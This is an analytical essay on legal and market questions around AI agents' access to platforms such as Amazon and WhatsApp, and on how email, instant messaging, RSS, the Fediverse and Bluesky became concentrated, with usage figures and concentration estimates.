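Amazon can still turn to contract law. The judges said in a footnote that their ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, hiQ won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

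But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and the people who have most clearly agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this problem in comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). If users are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones liable. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but it could warn them or close their accounts. Pattison and colleagues mention that an executive at X has already threatened to ban users who try automated access.

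The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. It protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit, but Amazon can still turn agents away, as it does with Muse.

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about whether Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August ruling rests.

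### A right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues published their paper three weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled. They too regard an agent as its user's tool, but they want that view to count against technical blocking and contract terms as well as hacking claims. They propose three principles.

The first is delegation, which means that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorized. Transparency would require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the person they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it. Under proportional restriction, a platform could limit agents only in response to a concrete risk, backed by evidence such as past incidents or safety tests. The limit would have to serve its stated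 aim, be the least restrictive way of doing so, and do more good than harm.

A cap on how often an agent may refresh a page would pass easily. A shop's ban on all outside agents to protect its own assistant would fail. The banks' read-only access might pass, but only until the banks can reliably check what a customer has authorized.

One objection is that platforms are allowed to stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, so they should be allowed to stop agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets something they would otherwise have paid for, while an agent was never a potential customer. They are right about the agent but overlook the company that makes it, which may learn what people buy when its assistant shops on Amazon and may earn commissions for sending them elsewhere. Their reply is much stronger for an agent that someone runs for themselves, or when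 the law bars the maker from using what it learns.

Advertising is a harder case. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue justifies blocking agents, since the law lets people use ad blockers. But a site can generally refuse to serve visitors who block its ads, and some news sites do. So the comparison supports a user's freedom to run an agent more than a site's duty to admit one. Pattison and colleagues also point to licensing deals and to small payments that agents could negotiate for each piece of content, which could replace some of the lost revenue, but they admit that they have no complete economic plan. Their principles allow restrictions based on cost, so a fee like Yelp's might be acceptable even if a ban to protect advertising was not.

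Website owners also fear that opening their sites to agents would let in scrapers that gather training data for AI models. Pattison and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that, at the peak in 2025, such scrapers produced up to 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users. They answer that a site could still block any visitor that fails to identify itself, and that an agent that also gathered training data would exceed its user's authorization. This answer is sound if sites can verify those identities, but otherwise a scraper could get in by claiming to be someone's agent.

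Some online communities may want to keep out even well-behaved agents. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban because many such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review edits. They would also let support groups and other forums meant for people exclude agents, but as exceptions that need a specific justification.

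The deepest disagreement is over whether agents need a business's consent at all. Constantin reports that Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Pattison and colleagues answer that platforms present themselves as neutral meeting places and so should not dictate how people use them. This argument suits a marketplace or a social network but is less convincing for a bank or an airline selling its own seats. There, the case for access without consent has to rest on the benefit to customers, which could be large if agents make it easy to compare prices or move savings.

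Someone would also have to decide which restrictions are proportionate, and a regulator would need technical evidence to judge whether a milder measure would have worked. Disclosure would at least put the stated reason for a restriction on record, so customers and rivals could challenge it.

### Duties to open up

US law offers little basis for requiring services to admit agents. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues look instead to new legislation and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission could act against a company that advertises full access to its service while secretly blocking customers' agents. This would push platforms to disclose that they block agents, but not to stop blocking them. The AI AGENT Act may go further, since its full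 title mentions access and "nondiscriminatory transfer," but it is only a discussion draft, which Senator Mark Warner released in June.

The European Union has already ordered one platform to open. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed its terms for business customers, and regulators feared that the change kept other companies' AI assistants off the service, leaving only Meta's own. Meta then offered its rivals access for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' access while the Commission completes an antitrust investigation. The Straits Times (2026), in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, adds that Meta could not charge for this access and had five working days to comply. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta faces fines of up to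 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Meta's complaint is partly fair, but a duty to open does little without some control over the price, because a platform could still keep competitors out by charging a fee they can't afford. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

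The WhatsApp order helps assistants reach users, but it does not let them act inside other companies' services, which is what the companies behind Comet and Muse want from Amazon. The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer in some respects. It places standing duties on very large platforms the Commission designates as gatekeepers, so regulators do not have to prove harm to competition in each case. Gatekeepers must let other companies' products use the same operating-system features as their own, which could help a rival assistant work properly on a phone. They must also give users, and anyone those users authorize, continuous access to the users' own data. With a customer's permission, an assistant could therefore request their order history from Amazon, but neither duty entitles it to place orders.

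Competition law may also favor platforms that never opened over those that opened and later closed. The Commission ordered Meta to restore access that rivals once had. The main US exception to the *Trinko* rule, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), involved a ski company that had sold a joint ticket with its smaller rival for years and then stopped. Amazon has kept outside agents out of its store from the start, so regulators would have to create access on new terms instead of restoring old ones. A platform has reason to hesitate before admitting agents on trial if ending the trial could bring an antitrust case.

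## How email, instant messaging and RSS became concentrated

A right to send agents into closed services would not by itself keep a network open. Email, instant messaging and RSS each came to depend heavily on a few companies even though anyone could still implement their protocols, a pattern called recentralization. Nottingham warns in RFC 9518 that open standards can't prevent it, and all three cases fit that warning, but the causes differed. Spam gave large email providers an advantage, Google pulled out of a chat network it had shared with others, and a free Google product crowded out most other RSS readers before Google shut it down.

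### Email and the cost of filtering

Anyone who owns an internet domain can run a mail server for it. Other servers look up a public entry, the MX record, to find where to deliver the domain's mail. The owner can point that record at a machine in the office or at Google's servers, and change it later without changing anyone's address.

Email's original design had no way to check who sent a message. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how volunteers responded to the spam of the 1990s with shared blocklists of abusive addresses. Any server operator could use a list, and a sender could find out roughly why it was listed and ask to be removed. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, which cut off innocent senders along with spammers, but people could dispute those mistakes in public.

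From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their mail through large networks of hijacked home computers. Providers turned to machine-learning filters, which improved as they learned from more mail. Large providers could also spread the cost of a filter over more mailboxes. A filter that costs $1 million a year comes to one cent per mailbox for a provider with 100 million mailboxes, and $1,000 per mailbox for a provider with 1,000. The small provider can rent a filter instead, but then another company decides which messages get through.

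Filters also began to judge senders on their past behavior. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) explains how Gmail identified the domain behind a message and scored its reputation. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007), Gmail's creator, Buchheit, objected to a plan by five US internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that a good reputation system could deliver mail reliably without punishing nonprofits and startups. Reputation turned out to be a workable alternative to fees, but new senders have no reputation yet.

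Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, describes giving up a personal mail server and calls email an oligopoly in which nobody can set up a new first-class server. Vadosware's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* replies that running a server has never been simpler. Both can be right, because better software makes a server easier to run without making Gmail accept its mail.

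Large providers have since turned some of their expectations into explicit rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who has ever sent about 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. Since February 2024, bulk senders have had to authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. If recipients report more than 0.3% of a sender's messages as spam, the sender loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

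Yahoo also introduced bulk-sender requirements in 2024 (Berezin, 2026, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*). Microsoft followed in May 2025 with authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. Most newsletter readers probably benefit from these rules. But the companies set the rules themselves, and newsletter publishers can't keep their Gmail readers without accepting Gmail's.

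The rules also had a limited effect. Google requires bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which specifies how other servers should handle mail that fails authentication, but it accepts a record that requests no action. Berezin found that 458,467 popular domains had a DMARC record in July 2026, but only 46.9% of them requested that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. Many of the others requested no action.

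### How concentrated email is

An MX record doesn't always show who handles a domain's mail. The record for gsipartners.com, for example, names a server on the company's own domain, but the server belongs to Google. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) therefore also looked at how each server identified itself and at its security certificate. When they checked 1,200 domains by hand, they found that their method had missed 21.

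They applied it to 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular websites from June 2017 to June 2021. Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. The share of domains that ran their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the domains that stopped running their own server went to Google or Microsoft.

The usual way to sum up such shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all the percentage shares in a market. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 while four firms with 10% each add 400 together. According to *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols (Position Paper)* (2021), the US Department of Justice treats a market as highly concentrated from 1,800 upward when it reviews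 mergers. The 2021 shares from Liu and colleagues give this result:

| Provider | Share of domains (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 28.5 | 812.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.8 | 116.6 |
| Yandex | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| Proofpoint | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Mimecast | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Next ten providers | 0.4 to 1.5 each | 7.2 |
| Everyone else | 43.1 in total | Less than 18 |
| **Index** | | **About 970 to 990** |

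No provider in the "everyone else" row has more than about 0.41%, which is why the whole row can add only 18 points.

The index can be below 1,000 even though Google has the power to set rules for senders, partly because the index counts domains rather than people or messages. A bakery with one mailbox counts as much as a university, and all the personal accounts at gmail.com, which Google's bulk-sender rules protect, share a single domain. Proofpoint and Mimecast also filter mail and pass it on, so some of their customers may keep their mailboxes at Google or Microsoft.

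The index also fits email poorly because it suits markets where customers can choose another supplier, whereas a sender can't choose the recipient's provider. Even a provider with 5% of mailboxes is the only route to its users, although losing access to them would hurt a sender less than losing access to a larger provider's users.

Newer measurements differ widely depending on which domains they count. Berezin, who works at an email marketing company, put Google at 21.8% and Microsoft at 16.8% of about 659,000 popular domains in July 2026, which gives an index of roughly 760 to 830. Rob (2026), in *State of Email DNS 2026*, counted 30.3 million domains, popular or not, and found that the two companies together had only 21.6%. The index for that count is about 300, or almost 400 if the Microsoft email service that GoDaddy resells is counted as Microsoft's. Google's share is higher among popular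 sites. W3Techs (2025) found that 16.7% of all websites used Gmail, compared with 33.4% of the top 10,000.

Counting messages produces a much higher figure. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues traced 105 million emails that passed through intermediate servers on their way to customers of Coremail, a Chinese provider. Microsoft took part in about 70% of the routes, and the index for these intermediate servers was 4,000. Mail sent to one Chinese provider's customers is not a random sample, and the study excluded mail that went directly from sender to recipient. Still, a company can handle a large share of messages while appearing in a modest share of MX records.

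Two studies found that the share of domains with their own mail server fell, but their estimates differ too much to form one trend line. Berezin's estimate fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026, while Liu and colleagues' was already down to 7.9% in 2021. Berezin's method counts some outsourced mail as self-hosted when the server carries the customer's own name.

### Instant messaging and the cost of leaving

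XMPP is an open protocol for chat that works much like email. Each user has an address on a server, and people on different servers can message each other. Independent servers that exchange messages like this form a federated network. The chat service Google Talk supported XMPP. The digital-rights group EFF explained in May 2013 that Google Talk users could chat with people on other services, including people who ran their own servers.

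Google was then replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not support XMPP. Windows PBX (2013) reports that Google manager Nikhyl Singhal presented this as a difficult decision. The connection took several more years to end. Disruptive Telephony (2015) reports that Google retired the interface for Talk in February 2015, though some messages could still travel between Google and other XMPP servers. *Google shutting down XMPP interoperability is a sad sign* (Psy-Q, 2017) reports that Google shut down the last part of Talk in June 2017.

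When a large provider leaves a federated network, its users lose much less than everyone else does. Suppose 90% of users are on one large server, and everyone's contacts are split in the same proportion. If the large server disconnects, its own users lose 10% of their contacts, while users of the small servers lose 90% and have a strong reason to move to the large one. Email has avoided a break like this, perhaps because no provider is large enough. If Gmail accepted mail only from other Gmail accounts, its users would be cut off from most of the businesses they deal with.

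*Reflections*, a 2016 essay by Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, argues that federated services also lose users because they can't change fast enough. A company that controls both the app and the servers can add a feature for everybody at once. In a federated network, many server operators and app makers have to adopt it before users can rely on it. WhatsApp brought end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the service that carries them, to over a billion people with one update, while email still lacks it by default. Marlinspike concluded that a federated messenger could be built but could not compete.

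Gultsch, in *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’*, replies that Marlinspike chose examples selectively, citing HTTP, which carries web pages, as a protocol stuck in time while ignoring what developers have built on top of it. A speaker in a talk published by CCC (2022), a German hackers' association, makes a similar point about the web, the Fediverse (a network of independent social media servers that includes Mastodon) and Matrix, an open protocol for federated chat. Matrix's developers later turned on end-to-end encryption by default for new private chats in their main app, in 2020, a change that Marlinspike's argument suggested was unlikely.

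These replies show that federated systems do change, but not that they keep up with centralized ones. Matrix added default encryption four years after WhatsApp and has far fewer users. The web is a stronger counterexample because it has billions of users and changes constantly. But a few companies make nearly all browsers, so a new feature can reach most people once three or four companies agree on it. Similarly, Google and Yahoo got hundreds of thousands of domains to publish DMARC records by making email delivery depend on them. Open protocols can change quickly, but often because a few large companies push the changes.

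The EU is trying to use the law to reconnect messaging services. The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let users in Europe exchange messages with people on rival services that ask to connect. This duty is separate from the antitrust order that made Meta readmit other companies' AI assistants. In November 2025, Meta announced the first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, in *Messaging Interoperability*. PPC Land reports that this followed more than three years of development and negotiation.

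The feature seems to have had little practical effect so far. A tester at the Swiss retailer Digitec found that Haiket offered only a waiting list and that BirdyChat's connection to WhatsApp did not work in Switzerland, which is outside the area the law covers. WhatsApp also leaves outside chats off by default, so a BirdyChat user has to persuade each friend on WhatsApp to change a setting first. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use the feature in 2026, but the number is probably small, because both partners are little known and most people will never open the setting. WhatsApp can no longer refuse to connect with other apps under the law, but a person whose friends are all on WhatsApp still has little reason to install BirdyChat.

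### RSS, podcasting and who earns the money

RSS lets a website publish a feed, a file that lists its newest articles. A program called a reader checks the feeds a person follows and collects the new items in one place. Google launched Google Reader in 2005. According to its Wikipedia article, other programs came to use it as a platform. When Google decided to close Reader, Bennett, a journalist who relied on it, wrote that the free product had been good enough to kill off most of its competition.

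Google closed Reader on July 1, 2013, citing declining use. Several replacements, including Feedly and Digg Reader, had already appeared by then (Muse, 2013, *Google Reader is dead, long live RSS*). People could move to them fairly easily because a subscription list fits in one small file and publishers didn't have to change their feeds. Relying on one free reader therefore did less lasting damage than Google Talk's departure from XMPP.

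Demand was a bigger problem for feeds. According to eWeek's *Google Reader Deserved to Die*, Twitter had replaced RSS as a popular source of news. Social platforms let people comment and share, and they suggested things to read, so users didn't have to look for feeds. Reader had its own sharing features, but Google moved them to its social network, Google+. By then, Google was paying attention to Facebook, according to Buttondown's *Google Reader was building the wrong future*. Publishers also had mixed feelings about RSS, because people who read the full article in a feed never saw the ads on the page. An agent that places an order without showing its user the shop creates the same problem.

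Podcasting also runs on RSS, but it stayed much more open. A podcast is a feed with audio files attached. Its maker can store the files with any hosting company, and listeners can subscribe in almost any app. Apple added podcasts to iTunes in 2005 and ran the most important directory for years, but it mainly pointed to feeds and files stored elsewhere. Other apps could search the directory too, so a new app didn't have to start with an empty catalog.

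Podcast advertising also helped. Hosts read advertisements aloud in the recording, so a show could earn money whichever app played it. Apple had the best chance of becoming a gatekeeper, but it earned most of its income from devices and had little to gain by charging shows for access.

Spotify did have a reason, and it paid for shows that only its own app would carry. The best known, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, became exclusive to Spotify in 2020 but returned to other platforms in 2024. YouTube may do more to make podcasting less open than Spotify's exclusives did. It hosts and recommends the videos and shares advertising revenue with their makers, so a show that depends on YouTube can't move its audience to another platform as easily as one that depends on its RSS feed.

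### What carries over to agents

Of the three mechanisms, the one that concentrated email applies most directly to agents. A shop that gets requests from thousands of unfamiliar agents, or a directory that fills up with spam listings, has much the same problem as a mail server. Serving each request uses resources, and the easiest rule is to admit agents from companies with a good record. A new independent agent would be in the same position as Fenollosa's mail server.

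The shares of agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured for Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 give a concentration index of about 3,250. They cover one vendor's network and measure traffic rather than domains, so they don't prove that agents are three times as concentrated as email. But they suggest that an open web of agents would start out more concentrated than email did.

Shops have one reason to accept unknown agents more readily than mail providers accept unknown senders. Google loses almost nothing when Gmail discards a legitimate newsletter, but a shop that turns away a legitimate agent may lose a sale. If a shop earns $6 on a good order and loses $60 on a fraudulent one, admitting unknown agents is profitable as long as fewer than one in eleven of their orders is fraudulent. This incentive exists only for sites that earn money when an agent completes its task, which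 excludes news sites funded by advertising.

Whether a large company could leave an open agent network as easily as Google left XMPP depends on what the agents do. Assistants that arrange meetings between people resemble chat. If 90% of people used one company's assistant, that company could stop connecting to other assistants and lose little. Shopping is different because a buyer's assistant needs sellers more than it needs other buyers' assistants. The maker of a very popular assistant could still drop the shared protocol and tell sellers to use its own instead, and most would probably comply.

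Agents that translate between systems, as Marro and Torr hope they can, would help with only part of this. Google chose not to connect Hangouts to XMPP, and differing message formats were not the lasting obstacle. An agent with a user's Hangouts login could have copied that user's messages between the two, but people without a Hangouts account would still have been cut off. BirdyChat and WhatsApp can already exchange messages, but the default setting still keeps most people apart.

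Agents' ability to translate between message formats weakens Marlinspike's argument. An older chat program can't display a kind of message that its makers didn't plan for, but an agent can often work out what an unfamiliar field means. A network of agents could therefore add many features without waiting for everyone to upgrade. Encryption is an exception because both sides need the same method and can't safely improvise one. Payments and proofs of identity have the same limitation, and mistakes with them do the most harm.

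A free assistant could crowd out its rivals much as Google Reader did, and it would probably be harder to leave than a feed reader because it knows so much about its user. The old assistant could make switching easier by writing down its user's preferences and permissions for the new one, if its maker allowed that. People who leave Gmail have to give everyone they know a new address, unless their address is on their own domain. An agent whose identifier is on its owner's domain could likewise change providers without notifying anyone, but most people have never bought a domain.

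Gamba and colleagues worry about who sets the rules for agents, and they want users to have formal representation and a way to challenge decisions that harm them. Anyone can propose changes to MCP, but they point out that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI fill the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, which controls its budget and membership criteria. User groups have no formal seat. Representation could help with the protocol itself, but a seat on a standards body would not have given small senders a vote on Gmail's rules for bulk senders, because Google set those itself. A similar rule for agents would more likely come from Amazon or a bank than from the foundation.

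Podcasting stayed open partly because its main directory earned Apple little. The same is unlikely to be true of shopping agents, because assistant makers and shops both hope to profit from deciding which product a buyer sees, and one company may handle both the search and the payment. Agents that look up museum hours, bus times or public records are closer to podcasting, because there is much less money in controlling who finds them.

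## What the Fediverse and the AT Protocol show about demand

The histories of email, chat and RSS don't settle whether people would choose a decentralized network if a closed one did the same job. Social media offers a rough test, because X (formerly Twitter) and Meta's Threads compete with two open networks. One is the Fediverse, the network of independent servers that includes Mastodon. The other runs on the AT Protocol, which the company Bluesky developed for the Bluesky app.

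### How the two designs work

In the Fediverse, a person opens an account on a server that someone else usually runs. Servers exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub, much as email servers exchange mail:

1. Ana, whose account is on a server in Bonn, writes a post.
2. Ana's server checks which servers the followers use and sends each of them a copy.
3. Those servers show the post to Ana's followers.
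4. When Tom replies from a server in Oslo, that server sends the reply to Bonn.

On the Fediverse, if Ana's followers are on five servers, only those five receive her post. Lemmer-Webber (2024), in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?*, calls this design message passing and notes that it keeps costs low. A family could run its own server on a computer the size of a Raspberry Pi. But a server shows only the replies it has received, so people on different servers may see different versions of the same conversation.

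The AT Protocol splits the work between separate services, as *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) explains:

1. A personal data server stores everything an account publishes.
2. A relay collects new posts, likes and follows from all the data servers and merges them into one stream.
3. An application such as Bluesky reads the stream, works out who replied to whom and shows the result.

Anyone may run any of these parts. An application that reads the whole stream can show every user the same complete conversation, but it has to process what everyone on the network publishes.

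The designs also differ in what users keep when they move. A Mastodon user who changes servers gets a new address, because the address contains the server's name. Followers can transfer automatically if the old server is still running, but old posts stay behind. An AT Protocol account has a permanent identifier that points to the account's current host and signing key (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026, *From Conversations to Commitments*). After a move, the identifier points to the new host, and the posts and followers stay with the account. Users also keep their visible name if it is on their own domain, but Bluesky controls names that end in bsky.social.

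### How many people use them

Active users are a better measure of demand than registered accounts, since an account may belong to someone who looked around once in 2022. Sources define "active" differently. bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats* is based on public actions such as posts, likes and follows. The analytics company Similarweb estimates how many people use the mobile app, including those who only read.

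FediDB's *Fediverse Software* gives lower figures for Mastodon than Mastodon's own statistics, which Birchler analyzed in October in *Why does this chart just go down?* (2026). Bell gives the monthly figure for Threads in *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users* (2026), and The Desk passes on daily figures for Threads and X.

| Network | Registered accounts | Active in a month | Active in a day |
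|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon, October 2026 | 8.6 to 10.5 million | 670,000 to 730,000 | – |
| Whole Fediverse, October 2026 | 13.9 million | 1.3 million | – |
| Bluesky, public actions, December 2026 | 48.0 million | – | 1.4 million |
| Bluesky, mobile app, mid-2026 | – | 10.4 million | About 3 million |
| Threads, mid-2026 | – | 500 million | 147 million |
| X, 2026 | – | About 557 million | 124 million (mobile) |

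Threads users can choose to share their posts with the Fediverse. There seems to be no public figure for how many do, so the 500 million can't count as Fediverse users.

All the figures for the open networks are unreliable. FediDB's total for the Fediverse includes 71,300 active accounts from a framework for running bots. It also lists only 1,590 active users for Misskey, a program with 1.25 million accounts, which suggests missing data rather than an empty network. *Growth of the Fediverse (20260222)* (2026) reports that another tracker's count of Mastodon users rose by more than half in a week in February 2026, apparently because its software had found servers it had previously missed.

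These errors are too small to change the comparison with the closed networks. Even if Bluesky had three times as many users as Similarweb estimates, it would still be about a tenth the size of Threads or X, according to Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026).

### What happened after each wave

Mastodon had 244,634 active users at the end of 2021, by its own count (Mastodon, 2021), and 470,000 by September 30, 2022. Elon Musk completed the purchase of Twitter a month later, and Mastodon gained more than two million active users in 31 days. About 1.1 million were left by the following summer. A second, smaller wave came when Twitter began requiring a login and limiting how much people could read, and the number has slowly fallen since then.

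Birchler estimates that 3–5% of the people who joined after the purchase still use Mastodon. Since September 2022, Mastodon has added about 6.9 million accounts and about 263,000 active users, which gives 3.8%. This assumes that everyone who was active before the purchase stayed. If they all left, every active user is a newcomer and the share is about 10%. The true share of people who stayed could be somewhat higher, because the sign-ups include bots and second accounts.

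By either estimate, most people who tried Mastodon stopped using it. But it has about three times as many active users as at the end of 2021, so the waves of sign-ups did lead to some lasting growth.

Bluesky's user base surged after the US election of November 2024. It passed 25 million that autumn, having more than doubled since October, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* reports that Similarweb's estimate of monthly app users then fell from an average of 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. A forum post, *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, cites a different count that fell from 15.1 million to under 5 million in about a year. The second count is well below Similarweb's throughout, but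 both fell steeply.

Part of such a drop comes from how active users are counted. Anders_S (2026) explains in *Bluesky tappar användare* that every new account counts as active at first, so the number of active users falls once sign-ups slow down. This explains the first months after a wave of sign-ups well. But someone who signs up and never returns drops out of a monthly count after about a month, so this effect can't be the main reason Bluesky was still shrinking a year and a half later.

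The people who stayed use Bluesky fairly often. About 29% of its monthly app users opened it on a given day in June, roughly the same share as for Threads, according to *Активна база користувачів Bluesky скорочується* (Сизов, 2026).

### Who hosts the accounts

The AT Protocol lets people keep using the Bluesky app with an account on someone else's server, but very few do. On October 24, 2026, the six largest independent hosts together had about 244,000 accounts, according to figures in bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026). This is roughly 0.5% of all accounts. The largest of the six, Bridgy Fed, connects people who actually use Mastodon and similar services. Without it, the share is about 0.3%.

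The share is growing from this low base. Independent hosts received 284 of the new accounts that day, or 1.5%. The European host Eurosky received 66 of them and gained 836 accounts over the week. If that day was typical, only about 460 of the 836 were new accounts, and a good part of Eurosky's growth came from people who moved an existing account.

Other parts of the network decentralized much faster. In 2024, when the vast majority of users had names under bsky.social, people outside Bluesky already ran tens of thousands of custom feeds. Two months after Bluesky opened labeling to them, they were also issuing most of the labels that help users filter or sort posts. Users can see what a custom feed gives them, such as posts about astronomy, but they would not ordinarily notice a different host.

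The Fediverse has many more independent hosts than the AT Protocol, including 8,699 servers for Mastodon alone. But *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes two pressures toward concentration: a few Mastodon servers attract users because they already have many people and popular posts, and a few hosting companies attract server operators because they are cheaper and make setup easier. About half of the Fediverse's active users use Mastodon's software, so its developers have considerable influence over how the network works.

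### The dispute over Bluesky

Lemmer-Webber, who helped write the ActivityPub standard, argued in November 2024 that Bluesky was neither decentralized nor federated, mainly because of the cost of running a complete relay and application. A relay needed about one terabyte of storage in July 2024 and about five by November. Few people could afford to keep up with that growth, so a large company would probably always remain at the center.

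Message passing scales better than having everyone run a complete copy of the network. Suppose 1,000 people each write ten posts a day, and each person's followers are on five other servers. Message passing requires 50,000 deliveries a day. If each person instead ran a complete copy of the network, every post would have to reach the other 999 people, requiring almost 10 million deliveries a day. Doubling the number of people would double the deliveries under message passing but quadruple them with complete copies.

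Newbold (2024), in *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization*, replied on behalf of Bluesky's engineers that nobody intended the whole network to run on small machines. Bluesky wanted large public conversations in which everyone sees the same replies, on a service no worse for users than a centralized one. Newbold also argued that somebody always builds a large index of a successful public network, as Google did for the web, so it was better to plan for such indexes and make them replaceable. Newbold cited nonprofits such as Wikipedia as evidence that a company need not run them.

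Newbold conceded that almost everyone was on Bluesky's servers, that private messages ran entirely through the company, and that a complete relay by then needed about 16 terabytes. But Newbold maintained that the design offered "credible exit," meaning that other providers could take over if Bluesky failed or turned against its users. Lemmer-Webber agreed that this was a worthwhile goal and thought Bluesky should describe itself that way.

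Lemmer-Webber and Newbold disagreed on whether Bluesky users could take their identities with them. Lemmer-Webber pointed out that Bluesky held most users' keys and ran the directory of identifiers, and concluded that it would keep control even over people who left. Newbold replied that someone who leaves can replace every key, and that Bluesky can't undo this after a 72-hour recovery period. Newbold seems right about people who have already moved. But the vast majority of users had no key of their own, so they needed Bluesky's help to start the move. Bluesky might not provide that help if it turned hostile, which is when users would most need to leave.

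The rest of the dispute was about the definition of "decentralized." Newbold used the definition in Nottingham's RFC 9518, under which a system is decentralized if "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required." Lemmer-Webber (2024), in *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization*, objected that this is a very weak standard because it leaves out who holds power. A company that hosts more than 99% of accounts comes close to being able to exclude members, set the terms for everyone and switch the network off, even if its users are free to leave. Bluesky's network is open and could become decentralized without a change of protocol, but by late 2026 it had not.

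### Why so few people choose decentralization

These figures may mean that people don't want decentralization. The best evidence for this is that 1.5% of new Bluesky accounts go to independent hosts. Users on those hosts get the same app and the same contacts, so neither worse service nor absent friends can explain why the other 98.5% stay with Bluesky. But most newcomers probably accept the host the app suggests without considering another, which reveals little about what they want. People may also value being able to leave even if they never do.

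Another explanation is that people would like decentralization but won't accept much inconvenience to get it. A new Mastodon user has to understand what a server is, and the choice of server has consequences. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes how a security flaw in October 2026 caused urgent work for the volunteers who run many servers, and how some servers, including Bonn.social, temporarily shut down. Bluesky spares its users most of this and has many times more users than Mastodon. This comparison favors the convenience explanation, although the two networks also attracted different people at different times. Convenience can't be the full explanation, because Bluesky was built to be as convenient as Twitter and still lost half of its app users.

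Network effects could also hide real demand. Birchler quotes M.G. Siegler on journalists who would rather not use X but have gone back because their businesses need its audience. X's count of active users doesn't distinguish them from satisfied users. Threads also supports this explanation, since it let people bring their contacts from Instagram and now has about fifty times as many monthly users as Bluesky's app. But the waves of 2022 and 2024 brought millions of people to the open networks together, which should have weakened the pull of the old network, and many of them still left the open networks again.

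Experiments could separate the explanations better than totals can:

- Bluesky could show a random group of newcomers three hosts with equal prominence and no default. If nearly all of them still chose Bluesky, indifference would be the likelier explanation.
- Mastodon could assign some newcomers to a reliable server automatically and let others choose from a list. A large difference in how many were still active six months later would point to convenience.
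- Researchers could compare people who joined with most of their contacts and people who joined almost alone. If only the first group stayed, network effects would explain more.

Threads is already a partial test of whether missing contacts are Mastodon's main problem. If they are, Mastodon should gain users as more people on Threads become reachable from it. Mastodon has kept shrinking, but without knowing how many Threads accounts are connected, it is hard to tell whether enough people are reachable for this to count as evidence.

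The evidence so far suggests that most people don't want decentralization enough to put in extra effort or lose contacts for it. No network has offered it without such drawbacks, so it is unknown how many people would choose it if one did.

### Agents and business buyers

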